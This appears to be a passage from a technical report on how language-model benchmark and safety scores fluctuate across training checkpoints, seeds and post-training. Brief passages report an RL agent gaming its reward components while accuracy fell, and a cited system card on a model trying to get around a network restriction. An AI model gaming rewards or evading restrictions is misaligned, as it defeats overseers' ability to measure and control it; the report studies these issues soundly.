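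Mathematics was the steadiest category in LLM-jp but, in relative terms, one of the least steady in OLMo 2. The LLM-jp category is a single set of short word problems in Japanese, so its steadiness is weak evidence about mathematics in general. Still, a spread measured on one test can't be assumed to hold for another test of the same subject. Nishida and colleagues saw no persistent short-term fluctuation in machine translation, the only category they scored with a graded measure of translation quality.

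### Are larger models steadier?

Scores on mathematics and code seem to vary less in the larger OLMo 2 models. From 1B to 32B, the relative standard deviation fell from 15.3% to 2.4% on GSM8K and from 25.1% to 4.7% on MBPP. It fell much less on several knowledge tests. It stayed at 1.4% on ARC Challenge from 7B upwards, and between 0.7% and 0.9% on WinoGrande at every size.

But a relative standard deviation also falls when the mean rises, and the larger models were far better at mathematics. At the end of pretraining the four models scored 3.3, 24.1, 37.3 and 56.2% on GSM8K. Converting to points gives a different picture. The table covers five tests for which comparable mean scores exist at all four sizes, including DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic:

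| Spread in points | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| WinoGrande | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| DROP | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Only TriviaQA scores became clearly steadier as model size increased, and all of that improvement came between 1B and 7B. The spread on GSM8K more than doubled over the same interval, because the 1B model solves only 3% of the problems and its score has little room to vary. The GSM8K spread then stayed the same from 7B to 32B. In points, none of the five tests became noticeably steadier between 7B and 32B.

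Nishida and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with seven models of 150 million to 13 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, exam questions and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), neither the average change in score between checkpoints nor the instability score fell consistently as models grew. But the comparison may slightly favour the small models, because the four smallest trained on batches half as large as the others. For them, 1,000 steps covered about 2 billion tokens instead of 4 billion, so their scores had less training between checkpoints in which to change.

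### Newer models and missing measurements

Some measurements from 2026 use newer models but are harder to compare. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, tracks SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, on nine Portuguese tests. The score moved by an average of 2.1 points per checkpoint on the Brazilian bar exam, 3.7 on the university entrance exam, 9.2 and 10.9 on two tests of recognising hate speech, and 12.7 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These changes are far larger than any in OLMo 2. The overall score was still rising, so they probably come from a long stretch of training and aren't estimates of late spread. Still, the exam scores rose fairly consistently, while the hate-speech scores jumped about with little lasting improvement, so a trend can't explain the hate-speech changes.

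A second example shows how a single checkpoint can mislead. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models learn better if they first train on an artificial language of matching brackets. For a model with 500 million weights, the extra training seemed to raise the score on BLiMP, a grammar test, by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint. Averaged over six checkpoints, the effect was −0.28 points, and the model with the extra training scored higher at only two of the six. The BLiMP effect changed sign in five or six of 12 such comparisons, depending on which checkpoints were averaged. None of the effects on the other downstream tasks changed sign. These runs lasted only about 10,000 steps, and a difference between two models includes noise from both, so the spread in a single long run would be smaller.

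Developers also tend to drop the tests whose scores vary most, so published results lean towards steadier ones. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, for example, began with ten Hindi benchmarks and kept six, partly because their scores were steady across checkpoints.

All the models above are base models, and the OLMo 2 figures were measured before the released base models were finished. After pretraining, the Allen Institute trained the OLMo 2 models further on selected data while lowering the learning rate to zero. This raised the 13B model's GSM8K score from 37.3% to 75.1%. The 1.3-point spread was measured before this further training, and the spread afterwards could be larger or smaller.

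Most of the benchmarks are also several years old and consist of short questions or small programs. None of them tests a dangerous capability. The strongest current models answer nearly all GSM8K problems correctly, so their scores on it can vary little. No leading developer has published comparable checkpoint-by-checkpoint figures for its own models, so outsiders can't tell whether the scores that matter for release vary by half a point or by five points.

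## Where does the variation come from?

A score can differ between two checkpoints because the weights have changed, or because the test doesn't give the same result twice. Testing one checkpoint several times helps to tell the two causes apart, since it shows how much the score varies when the weights stay the same.

### Why the weights keep moving

Each training step uses a batch, a small random sample of the training text. The training program uses the batch to calculate a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A different batch would have given a slightly different gradient. Early in training this hardly matters, because nearly all batches push the weights in roughly the same direction. Near a low point of the loss, the average gradient is close to zero, so each step depends mostly on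 which batch was drawn, and the weights wander around the low point instead of settling on it.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how far the weights wander under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest form of this method. For a single weight their result reduces to

variance of the weight ≈ (learning rate × variance of one example's gradient) / (2 × batch size × curvature)

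where the curvature measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the low point. Halving the learning rate halves the variance, and so does doubling the batch. The weights wander furthest in flat directions, where moving them barely changes the loss. Some of those directions may still matter for a particular test, which would explain how a score can keep moving while the loss stays level.

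The formula assumes small steps, a bowl-shaped loss, and normally distributed gradient noise of constant size. Language models meet these conditions only roughly, but the main prediction has experimental support. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) compared dividing the learning rate by 16 with multiplying the batch size by 16 at the same point in training. The two changes produced very similar curves of validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) found that with very large batches, where there is little gradient noise to remove, a constant learning rate with weight averaging generally did better than a gradually falling learning rate.

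By this formula, lowering the learning rate a hundredfold, as Agrusa and colleagues did, should eventually make the standard deviation of the weights ten times smaller, but this can take a long time. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* uses a simple model in which each step reduces a weight's distance from the low point by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the curvature. At a learning rate a hundred times lower, the weights therefore settle a hundred times more slowly, and in flat directions the run may end before they settle.

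The size of the effect also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. According to *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026), if the gradient noise has a constant size, the variance under plain gradient descent falls in proportion to the learning rate. For an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, it falls with the square of the learning rate. If the noise instead fades along with the gradient, plain gradient descent can settle without any learning-rate decay. The paper measured the noise on one real task and found it was between these two cases, so the tenfold figure is only a rough guide.

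Wen (2024) conjectures in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* that the loss is shaped like a river valley with steep sides. At a high learning rate, the weights swing from one side to the other while also moving downstream. Lowering the rate damps the swings, so the loss drops sharply. This conjecture helps explain why scores can show both a trend and back-and-forth movement. It also suggests that neighbouring OLMo 2 checkpoints should differ less at the very end of training than in the measurements above, which were taken before the learning rate fell to zero. The new data in that last stage could still add a trend.

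### Questions at the edge of a model's ability

A small movement of the weights changes the score only if it changes an answer. Suppose a test has 500 questions. The model always gets 250 right and 150 wrong, and at each checkpoint it has an even chance on each of the other 100. The average score is (250 + 50)/500, or 60%. If the questions flip independently of one another,

variance of the score = (1/n²) × sum of p(1 − p) over all questions

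where n is the number of questions and p is the chance of getting a given question right. Each uncertain question contributes 0.25 to the sum and the others contribute nothing. The variance is 25/250,000, or 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01. The score therefore has a standard deviation of 1 point, and most checkpoints will score between 58% and 62% with no change in underlying ability.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested this formula on image classifiers by training the same small network 60,000 times with different random seeds. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test images scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. Jordan estimated that accuracy on all possible images of the same kind varied by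 0.033 points between runs, so nearly all the variation was in which test images each network happened to get right.

The formula underestimated the variation among networks that trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, against a predicted 0.22, so some of these networks really were better than others. The same was true of BERT-Large, an early language model, after fine-tuning. Its scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and real differences in accuracy alone would have produced 2.08. Real differences also grew when the test images were unlike the training images. For networks trained on photographs, the estimated standard deviation of these differences was 0.034 points on other photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Tests of dangerous capabilities often involve material that is rare in the training data, so more of the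 variation in their scores may also be real.

Even a weak tendency for questions to flip together greatly increases the variation. If the correlation between any two of our 100 uncertain questions is 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 1 point to 2.4. The correlation can come from a shared cause, such as a checkpoint that leans towards "yes" on a yes-no test or puts its answers in a format that the grading program can't read.

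OLMo 2 shows signs of this. The 13B model's score on ARC Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If questions flipped independently, about 450 of the test's roughly 1,200 would each need a 50% chance of being answered correctly to produce that much variation. That is possible but seems high for checkpoints so close together, so some of the questions probably flipped together. Heineman and colleagues published question-level data that could be used to check this directly.

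### Why the same checkpoint can get different scores

When a model writes an answer, the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Because of this randomness, a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem may solve it in one test and fail in the next. The formula above applies again, with p as the chance of success in a single attempt.

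Wang and colleagues distinguished this sampling noise from the noise caused by changes in the weights, and tried to reduce each separately. For a 4-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, averaging the weights of five recent checkpoints raised Kendall's τ from 0.27 to 0.37, while giving the model credit if any of 16 attempts succeeded raised it to 0.61. For a 1-billion-parameter model, averaging weights helped more, raising τ from 0.13 to 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the 16 attempts. It seems the main source of noise can differ even between models of the same family. The comparison is loose, though, because allowing 16 attempts also makes the test easier.

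At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated tests should agree. But Sida Wang (2025) warns in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this is brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. At the next checkpoint, a tiny change in the weights can make a different token the most likely one, which can change the rest of the answer. Scores can therefore jump between checkpoints even when retesting a single checkpoint shows no noise.

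In practice, even temperature zero doesn't make results fully repeatable. Computers round the numbers they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the chip, the software and which other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

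Automated graders also add variation when they give different marks to the same answer. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents that combines formal checks with a model's judgement, repeated one evaluation five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Whether the agent completed the task accounted for 60.5% of the variance, and most of the rest came from two other parts of the score. That remainder overstates the grader's inconsistency, because the agent also did different work each time. Grading the same work twice would isolate the grader's inconsistency.

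### Agent tests

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line and reacting to the results. An early difference in wording can lead it to open a different file and then arrive at a different solution. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The study tested three open models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times.

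The standard deviations ranged from about 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, and one model's standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points when the temperature went from 0.6 to zero. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a developer who uses it to get steadier results may underestimate what the model can do.

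Independent flips explain most of this noise. With one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times, so 37.4% of tasks, or 187, had mixed results. By the formula above, that many mixed tasks should give a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points, and the measured value was 1.5. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the same calculation gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.1.

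Other agent tests show a similar amount of noise, but with fewer repeats. *Credit Where It Matters* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of a test of command-line tasks for each of its models, with five attempts at every task. The standard deviations had a median of about 1.1 points and ranged from 0.13 to 3.97. With so many estimates from only three runs each, chance alone could make the largest more than ten times the smallest.

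*EvoWeb* (2026) provides some of the little public evidence on leading developers' models. In its test, coding agents make a series of changes to 32 web applications. Across three runs, the grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 (0.4 percentage points) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 (2.5 points) for two other Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The calculation divides by three, the number of runs, instead of the usual two, which makes the values about 18% smaller. These figures measure only how much the released models' results vary on retesting, not how much scores varied between checkpoints during training.

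### Separating checkpoint variance from measurement noise

The spread of scores across checkpoints normally includes measurement noise. If every checkpoint answers the same questions and the developer has removed any trend,

observed variance = checkpoint variance + repeat-test variance / number of repeats

Here the checkpoint variance is the variance caused by changes in the weights. The repeat-test variance is the square of the measurement noise. It is divided by the number of repeats because a developer may test each checkpoint several times and average the results.

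Suppose a developer tests each checkpoint once and finds a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Repeated tests of a single checkpoint have a standard deviation of 1.5. Standard deviations don't subtract directly, but variances do:

2.0² − 1.5² = 4.00 − 2.25 = 1.75

Differences in the weights alone would produce a standard deviation of √1.75, or 1.3 points. Averaging three tests per checkpoint would reduce the observed standard deviation to √(1.75 + 0.75), or 1.6 points. More tests would bring it closer to 1.3 points, but not below.

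These variances can also be given as shares of the total. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) does this for agent tests using the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between set-ups. If each checkpoint counts as a set-up, the share in our example is 1.75/4.00, or 44%. Averaging three tests per checkpoint raises it to 70%.

The subtraction can be very imprecise. If the 2.0 points came from 20 independent checkpoints, the 95% range for the true value is about 1.5 to 2.9. Even if the developer knew the measurement noise exactly, the part due to the weights could be from 0.2 to 2.5 points. With fewer checkpoints, the result can be negative, which means only that the data can't separate the two sources.

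The noise is easier to measure if the developer keeps the results for each question. Sida Wang considers a test of 100 questions, run five times, in which the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. A standard deviation calculated from the five total scores will typically be off by about a third. Calculating each question's variance across the five runs and averaging those variances brings the typical error below 2%. This works only if the questions vary independently, so it would miss a server fault that spoils many answers at once.

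The repeats also have to vary everything that could differ between tests of different checkpoints. If the developer tests one checkpoint on old servers and the next on new ones, but does all the repeats on the new ones, any effect of the server change will look like checkpoint variance. Changing the grader partway through causes the same problem.

### Why the choice of questions matters less between checkpoints

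The 500 questions in our example are themselves a sample from all the questions the test's makers could have written. Sida Wang splits the total variance of a score accordingly:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the answers

The answers contribute a standard deviation of 1 point, as before. The contribution from the questions depends on how much the model's chance of success varies between them. That chance is 1 for 250 questions, 0.5 for 100 and 0 for 150, so its standard deviation is 0.44. Dividing by √500 gives 1.9 points. Adding the variances from the two sources gives a total standard deviation of 2.2 points, which is also the ordinary standard error for a score of 60% on 500 questions.

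The 1.9 points from the choice of questions cancel when two checkpoints answer the same questions and have the same chance of answering each correctly. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 3.1 if each checkpoint answered a fresh set of questions. The cancellation is incomplete when the model has really changed, because a different set of questions might include more of those on which it improved. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Sida Wang found that the choice of questions contributed only about a sixth as much noise as the variation in answers.

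But the noise from the choice of questions doesn't cancel when someone uses a single score to make a claim about a wider skill. The relevant noise is 1 point if a policy depends on whether the model scores below 65% on these 500 questions, but 2.2 points if it depends on whether the model would succeed on fewer than 65% of all such tasks. Repeating the test or adding checkpoints can't reduce the 1.9 points that come from the questions, since every repeat uses the same ones. So even very steady scores can be a few points away from the model's success rate on the wider set of tasks.

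### Differences between training runs

Scores vary between seeds for some of the same reasons that they vary between checkpoints. In the 1B runs by Heineman and colleagues, the benchmarks that were noisy across seeds tended to be noisy across checkpoints too, probably because a short test with many borderline questions is noisy whatever makes the weights differ. The researchers averaged the final checkpoints of each run before comparing runs, which removed much of the checkpoint noise. A developer who compares one checkpoint from each of two runs gets both kinds of noise.

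Madaan and colleagues trained a 7B model ten times with different seeds, keeping even the data order the same. The table compares the spread in scores across seeds, in points, with the standard error, calculated here from their 95% intervals.

| Benchmark | Questions | Seed spread (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
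| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, comparing answer texts | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Independent flips can't produce a seed spread larger than the standard error. The seed spread was larger on 5 of the study's 14 benchmarks, including three in the table, so the answers to many questions on those tests must have changed together from one run to another. On the lettered version of MMLU, the models were still guessing, and each model's different starting point may have biased it towards a different letter. When the models chose between the answer texts instead of the letters, the seed spread on the same questions was less than half as large.

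Sida Wang found a similar contrast with a different method. Pairs of runs differed significantly on Natural Questions more often than expected by chance, and on HellaSwag less often.

Models with similar scores can also give different answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, varying both the starting weights and the data order. Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

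Two of the ten largest models were outliers in accuracy, and both had spikes in loss during training. An estimate based on the other eight runs would not have predicted these outliers.

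## How large is the spread during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Developers release models after fine-tuning and usually reinforcement learning, so scores from these stages matter more for release than base-model scores. They are also harder to interpret. In pretraining, a flat loss curve shows roughly where the late checkpoints begin. But in fine-tuning, the loss can start rising while the model is still improving, and in reinforcement learning, the reward can stay level while the model gets worse.

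### Loss during fine-tuning

Developers often track validation loss, which here means the loss on held-out example answers. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), researchers fine-tuned agents on another model's demonstrations and measured the loss on demonstrations of 818 other tasks. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss was lowest after the first pass through the training data, but the checkpoint that did best on the tasks themselves always came from the third pass or later. The checkpoint with the lowest loss would have scored between 2.1 and 6.7 points below the best one, with a median gap of 3.9.

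This can happen because the loss depends on the exact words of the example answer. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the total loss. At a probability of 0.001, it adds 6.9. As training repeats the same examples, the model becomes more confident, including about wordings that differ from the held-out answers. A few very improbable tokens can then raise the average loss even as the model gets more answers right.

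### The gap between the best and worst checkpoints

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested 1,038 checkpoints from 75 fine-tuning runs. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Each run used about 2,700 training examples of school arithmetic, harder mathematics or commonsense questions. Most runs made about three passes through the examples and used LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the model. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end of each run, which gave 10 or 11 checkpoints each for 63 runs and 31 each for the other 12.

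The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points. This gap covers the whole run, including a checkpoint only a tenth of the way through most runs, so it can't be read as the standard deviation at a plateau. It also grows with the number of checkpoints. If scores are normally distributed with no trend, 10 checkpoints span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, and 31 span about 4.1. So even without a trend, a 3.5-point gap across 11 checkpoints would mean a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points.

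The late spread was probably smaller still. On average, the best checkpoint scored 0.97 points above the last one, and the worst scored roughly 2.5 points below the last one. Without a trend, the last checkpoint should be about as far from the best as from the worst, so weak early checkpoints probably account for much of the gap. If all 11 scores varied independently around a fixed level, a lead of 0.97 points would imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If only the last five had reached that level, the standard deviation would be about 0.8 points. These rough estimates are similar to many of the base-model figures.

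### Does picking the best-scoring checkpoint help?

A developer who sees a gap of several points may want to keep the checkpoint with the highest score. Chang and colleagues tested three ways of choosing a checkpoint. The first picks the one with the most correct answers on a validation set, and the second picks the one with the lowest validation loss. The third, which doesn't need an answer key, finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. The table shows how the chosen checkpoint compared with the last one on separate test questions, in points, with 95% intervals.

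| Method of choosing | 60 mathematics runs | 12 commonsense runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest validation accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Choosing by validation accuracy was no better on average than keeping the last checkpoint, and choosing by loss was worse. The commonsense result is especially useful because the researchers fixed their plan before training those 12 models. The intervals still include a gain of about a third of a point, and results varied between set-ups. In mathematics, choosing by accuracy helped in 9 of the 19 combinations of model and training method and hurt in 10. The learning rate fell steadily during every run, which probably favours the last checkpoint. A run that ends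 at a high learning rate might benefit more from choosing among checkpoints.

The validation sets were too small to find the best checkpoint reliably. The mathematics sets had just over 300 questions. If exactly one of two checkpoints is right on 10% of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.10/310), or 1.8 points, which is larger than the differences the developer is looking for. Using the full set instead of 32 questions raised the chosen checkpoint's score by 0.32 points, but this only brought it level with the last checkpoint.

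The benefit looks much bigger if the same questions are used to choose the checkpoint and to judge it. Chang and colleagues randomly split each test's questions into two halves in 200 different ways. For each split, they picked the checkpoint that scored highest on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves, then swapped the halves and repeated the comparison. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other half (interval −0.22 to +0.34), so nearly all of the apparent gain came from which questions were in the selecting half.

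If scores vary because individual answers flip independently, doubling the number of questions should divide the best checkpoint's lead by √2, from 1.33 points to 0.94. The measured lead on the full test was 0.97, which fits this explanation. Jordan's image classifiers showed the same pattern.

For a release decision, this kind of selection could make a model look safer than it is. A developer might choose the checkpoint with the lowest score on a dangerous-capability test and report that score, even though it was low partly by luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint on different questions avoids the problem. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how models learn to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint at every step of reinforcement learning, chose one using a fixed set of newly generated questions, and reported its results on separate benchmarks.

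### Reward during reinforcement learning

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

A loss of zero can therefore mean that a batch had no useful comparisons, not that training is finished. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a mathematics run in which a 32-billion-weight model had zero loss on 70% of steps but kept learning on the rest. The book is one practitioner's record of training on one or a few chips, and many of its figures come from single runs.

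Accuracy can also fall while the reward stays steady. Verma trained an agent to answer questions by searching for information, and rewarded it both for correct answers and for other things, such as basing its answers on what it found. The reward held at 0.50 while the share of correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the agent made up for wrong answers by collecting the other rewards. If each score came from 500 questions, the fall is about 2.6 standard errors, so it was probably real. It would be less certain if Verma used the much smaller tests from early in the work.

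Verma also estimates that the reward lagged behind the model's ability by 50 to 100 steps, a rule of thumb from Verma's own runs. If so, a reward that has been flat for ten steps is weak evidence that the model has settled. It isn't clear, though, what the lag is measured against. Verma suggests measuring it by comparing the reward curve with scores on held-out questions, but elsewhere lists those scores among the signals that lag.

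Reward levels from different stages of training can't be compared directly either. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports an average reward of 0.822 at the end of one stage and 0.602 at the start of the next. The drop was not a loss of ability, because Microsoft had changed the mix of tasks and added a grading requirement.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest reward did not consistently beat keeping the last one in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three models with up to a billion weights, using three random seeds for each, and saved ten checkpoints per run. They tested the models trained on school arithmetic in 12 combinations of model and mathematics test. Choosing by reward on held-out questions gave a higher average score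 than the last checkpoint in six combinations and a lower one in the other six. Choosing by training reward did better in seven, worse in four and equally well in one.

Most of these differences were no larger than the standard deviation across seeds. The noisiest test, AMC23, has 50 questions by the researchers' count, so each is worth two points. For one model, the chosen checkpoint's score had a standard deviation of 13.9 points across the three seeds.

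### Small tests can exaggerate the spread

In the two training runs that led to released versions of Microsoft's Copilot editing model, checkpoints passed between 14 and 19 of the 19 cases in a screening test, or 74% to 100%. Other experimental runs had lower averages and varied more. The cases covered mistakes the developers especially wanted to avoid, and a language model judged each answer as a pass or a fail. The developers ran the test every 100 training steps, then as often as every 10 steps around promising checkpoints.

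Chance could explain much of that range. If every case had a 90% chance of passing at each checkpoint, the number of passes would have a mean of 17.1 and a standard deviation of 1.3. About one checkpoint in 28 would pass 14 cases or fewer, and about one in seven would pass all 19. A few dozen checkpoints could therefore cover the whole range without any change in the model's ability. The judge may also have been inconsistent.

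Some of the differences were probably real. Each run had an unbroken series of checkpoints that passed at least 18 cases. If each case had an independent 90% chance of passing, any given four consecutive checkpoints would all reach 18 only about 3% of the time, so a long series would point to a lasting difference. One failure was certainly persistent, because every tested checkpoint of the second model duplicated code in the same case.

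For each model, Microsoft released a checkpoint with the highest score in its run, 19 for the first model and 18 for the second. The Copilot report warns that these scores are not independent evidence of quality, because Microsoft had used the test to help choose the checkpoints. The developers also used larger tests, internal trials and experiments with users. Across nine versions of the second model, the 19-case score had almost no correlation with how much suggested code users kept (0.11 and 0.12 for two measures). The test may still have been useful, since screening had probably already removed the worst checkpoints and left little variation to correlate with.

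Verma's search agent is a clearer example of noise from a small test. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on about 36 TriviaQA questions but 55.6% on 500. The same checkpoint's score on another set of factual questions fell from 41.7% to 35.0%. With 36 questions, the standard error is about 8 points, so an 11-point fall is unremarkable. Verma had also chosen this checkpoint for its high scores, so some fall was to be expected.

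However, a larger test doesn't remove every source of error. Verma twice evaluated the same model with 500 questions per test set and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Even if each average had come from only 500 questions in total, the gap would be 2.7 standard errors, so the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation. Verma hasn't found the cause, but lists possible differences in the question files, the tool description, the search system, the way the software extracted answers and the checkpoint file. If the test set-up caused the gap of nearly eight points, it would matter more for a release threshold than most of the checkpoint spreads measured so far.

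### Changes that noise can't explain

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model scored 36.8% at step 290 of reinforcement learning and 42.6% at step 410. Scores from repeated tests of each checkpoint had standard deviations of only 0.5 and 0.6 points, so measurement noise can't explain the 5.8-point rise. The second checkpoint was the best of its run, which may have inflated the rise slightly, but the model was clearly still improving.

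For a 4-billion-weight model in the same study, the score rose from 59.0% at step 140 to 66.5% at step 230, but the repeated tests had standard deviations of 5.6 and 4.2 points. The difference between two such results has a standard deviation of 7.0 points, about as large as the 7.5-point rise. The reported scores are averages of eight attempts, so if the standard deviations describe single attempts, the noise in the averages would be only about a third as large, and the rise would probably be real. The small model's higher scores also suggest that it was given a different test, so its noisier results may not be due to its size.

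Continued reinforcement learning can also make a model worse. When Li and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on one set of command-line tasks, its reward rose at first and then fell. On a separate test, the model scored 11.1% after this training, compared with 15.3% before it. The standard deviations across three repeated evaluations were 0.3 and 0.8 points, much smaller than the 4.2-point drop. Late in the run, the gradients were close to zero, which could easily be mistaken for training having settled. With a different set of training tasks and a newer version of the test, the score rose from 10.6% to 17.8%.

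Repeating a whole run can change the result as well. Verma puts the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe at about 5 points, several times the seed spreads that Madaan and colleagues found in pretraining. The number of runs needed to compare two recipes is roughly

runs per recipe ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

where the two constants give 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A difference of 5 points takes about 16 runs of each recipe, and a difference of 2 points takes about 99. Few developers could afford that many, so small differences between recipes will usually remain uncertain.

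Whether a model passes a fixed threshold can depend on when it is tested. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 on arithmetic problems with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. Of 96 runs that began from checkpoints late in the model's development, 35 reached 50% accuracy at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 finished at or above 50%. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model a useful signal, so its gains may last longer.

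The same researchers also trained OLMo 2 checkpoints using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Two checkpoints that had both scored 3.5% before this training reached best scores of 8.5% and 55.0%. A checkpoint's low score is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do after a little more training.

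## Do safety scores vary across checkpoints more than capability scores?

When failures are rare, chance usually moves a safety score by only a few tenths of a point. That is less than it moves most capability scores, but it can be large relative to the failure rate. Training can change a model's behaviour far more than chance does, sometimes after the model's skill at the training task has levelled off. Few studies measure safety and capability on the same late checkpoints, so how much safety scores fluctuate late in training is still largely unknown.

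### When failures are rare

Suppose a checkpoint gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, a failure rate of 2%. The standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 points

A capability score of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.55 points, so in points the safety score is more than three times as steady. But 0.44 points is 22% of the failure rate, while 1.55 points is less than 3% of the capability score. If the next checkpoint has the same true failure rate, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 0.63 points. Measured rates of 1.4% and then 2.6% would be unremarkable, although harmful answers would seem to have nearly doubled. (This assumes that many requests each have a small chance of causing a failure. If the same 20 requests fail every time, retesting adds no noise.)

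The relative standard deviation also changes depending on whether the developer counts refusals or failures, as the earlier refusal example showed. Log-odds, the logarithm of the number of failures divided by the number of successes, avoid this problem because counting the other way only changes the sign. On this scale, the standard error is √(1/failures + 1/successes), which is 0.23 for the safety score and 0.06 for the capability score, so the safety score is now noisier. Log-odds are also better than percentage points for judging harm, because a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the number of harmful answers that users receive.

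A test with no failures can still leave the true failure rate quite uncertain. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of 100 passes in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a perfect result in 100 trials puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3%, with 95% confidence. For larger tests with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Small failure counts also vary a lot by chance. At a true rate of 1%, a test with 100 trials shows no failures 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

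Some behaviours are too rare for ordinary tests to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that monitoring of the model's internal use found attempts to get around a network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of responses. If a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of trials, a test with 1,000 trials has about a 90% chance of missing it. The developer would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

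Tests that allow an attacker many attempts can make a tiny change look large. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in 200 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

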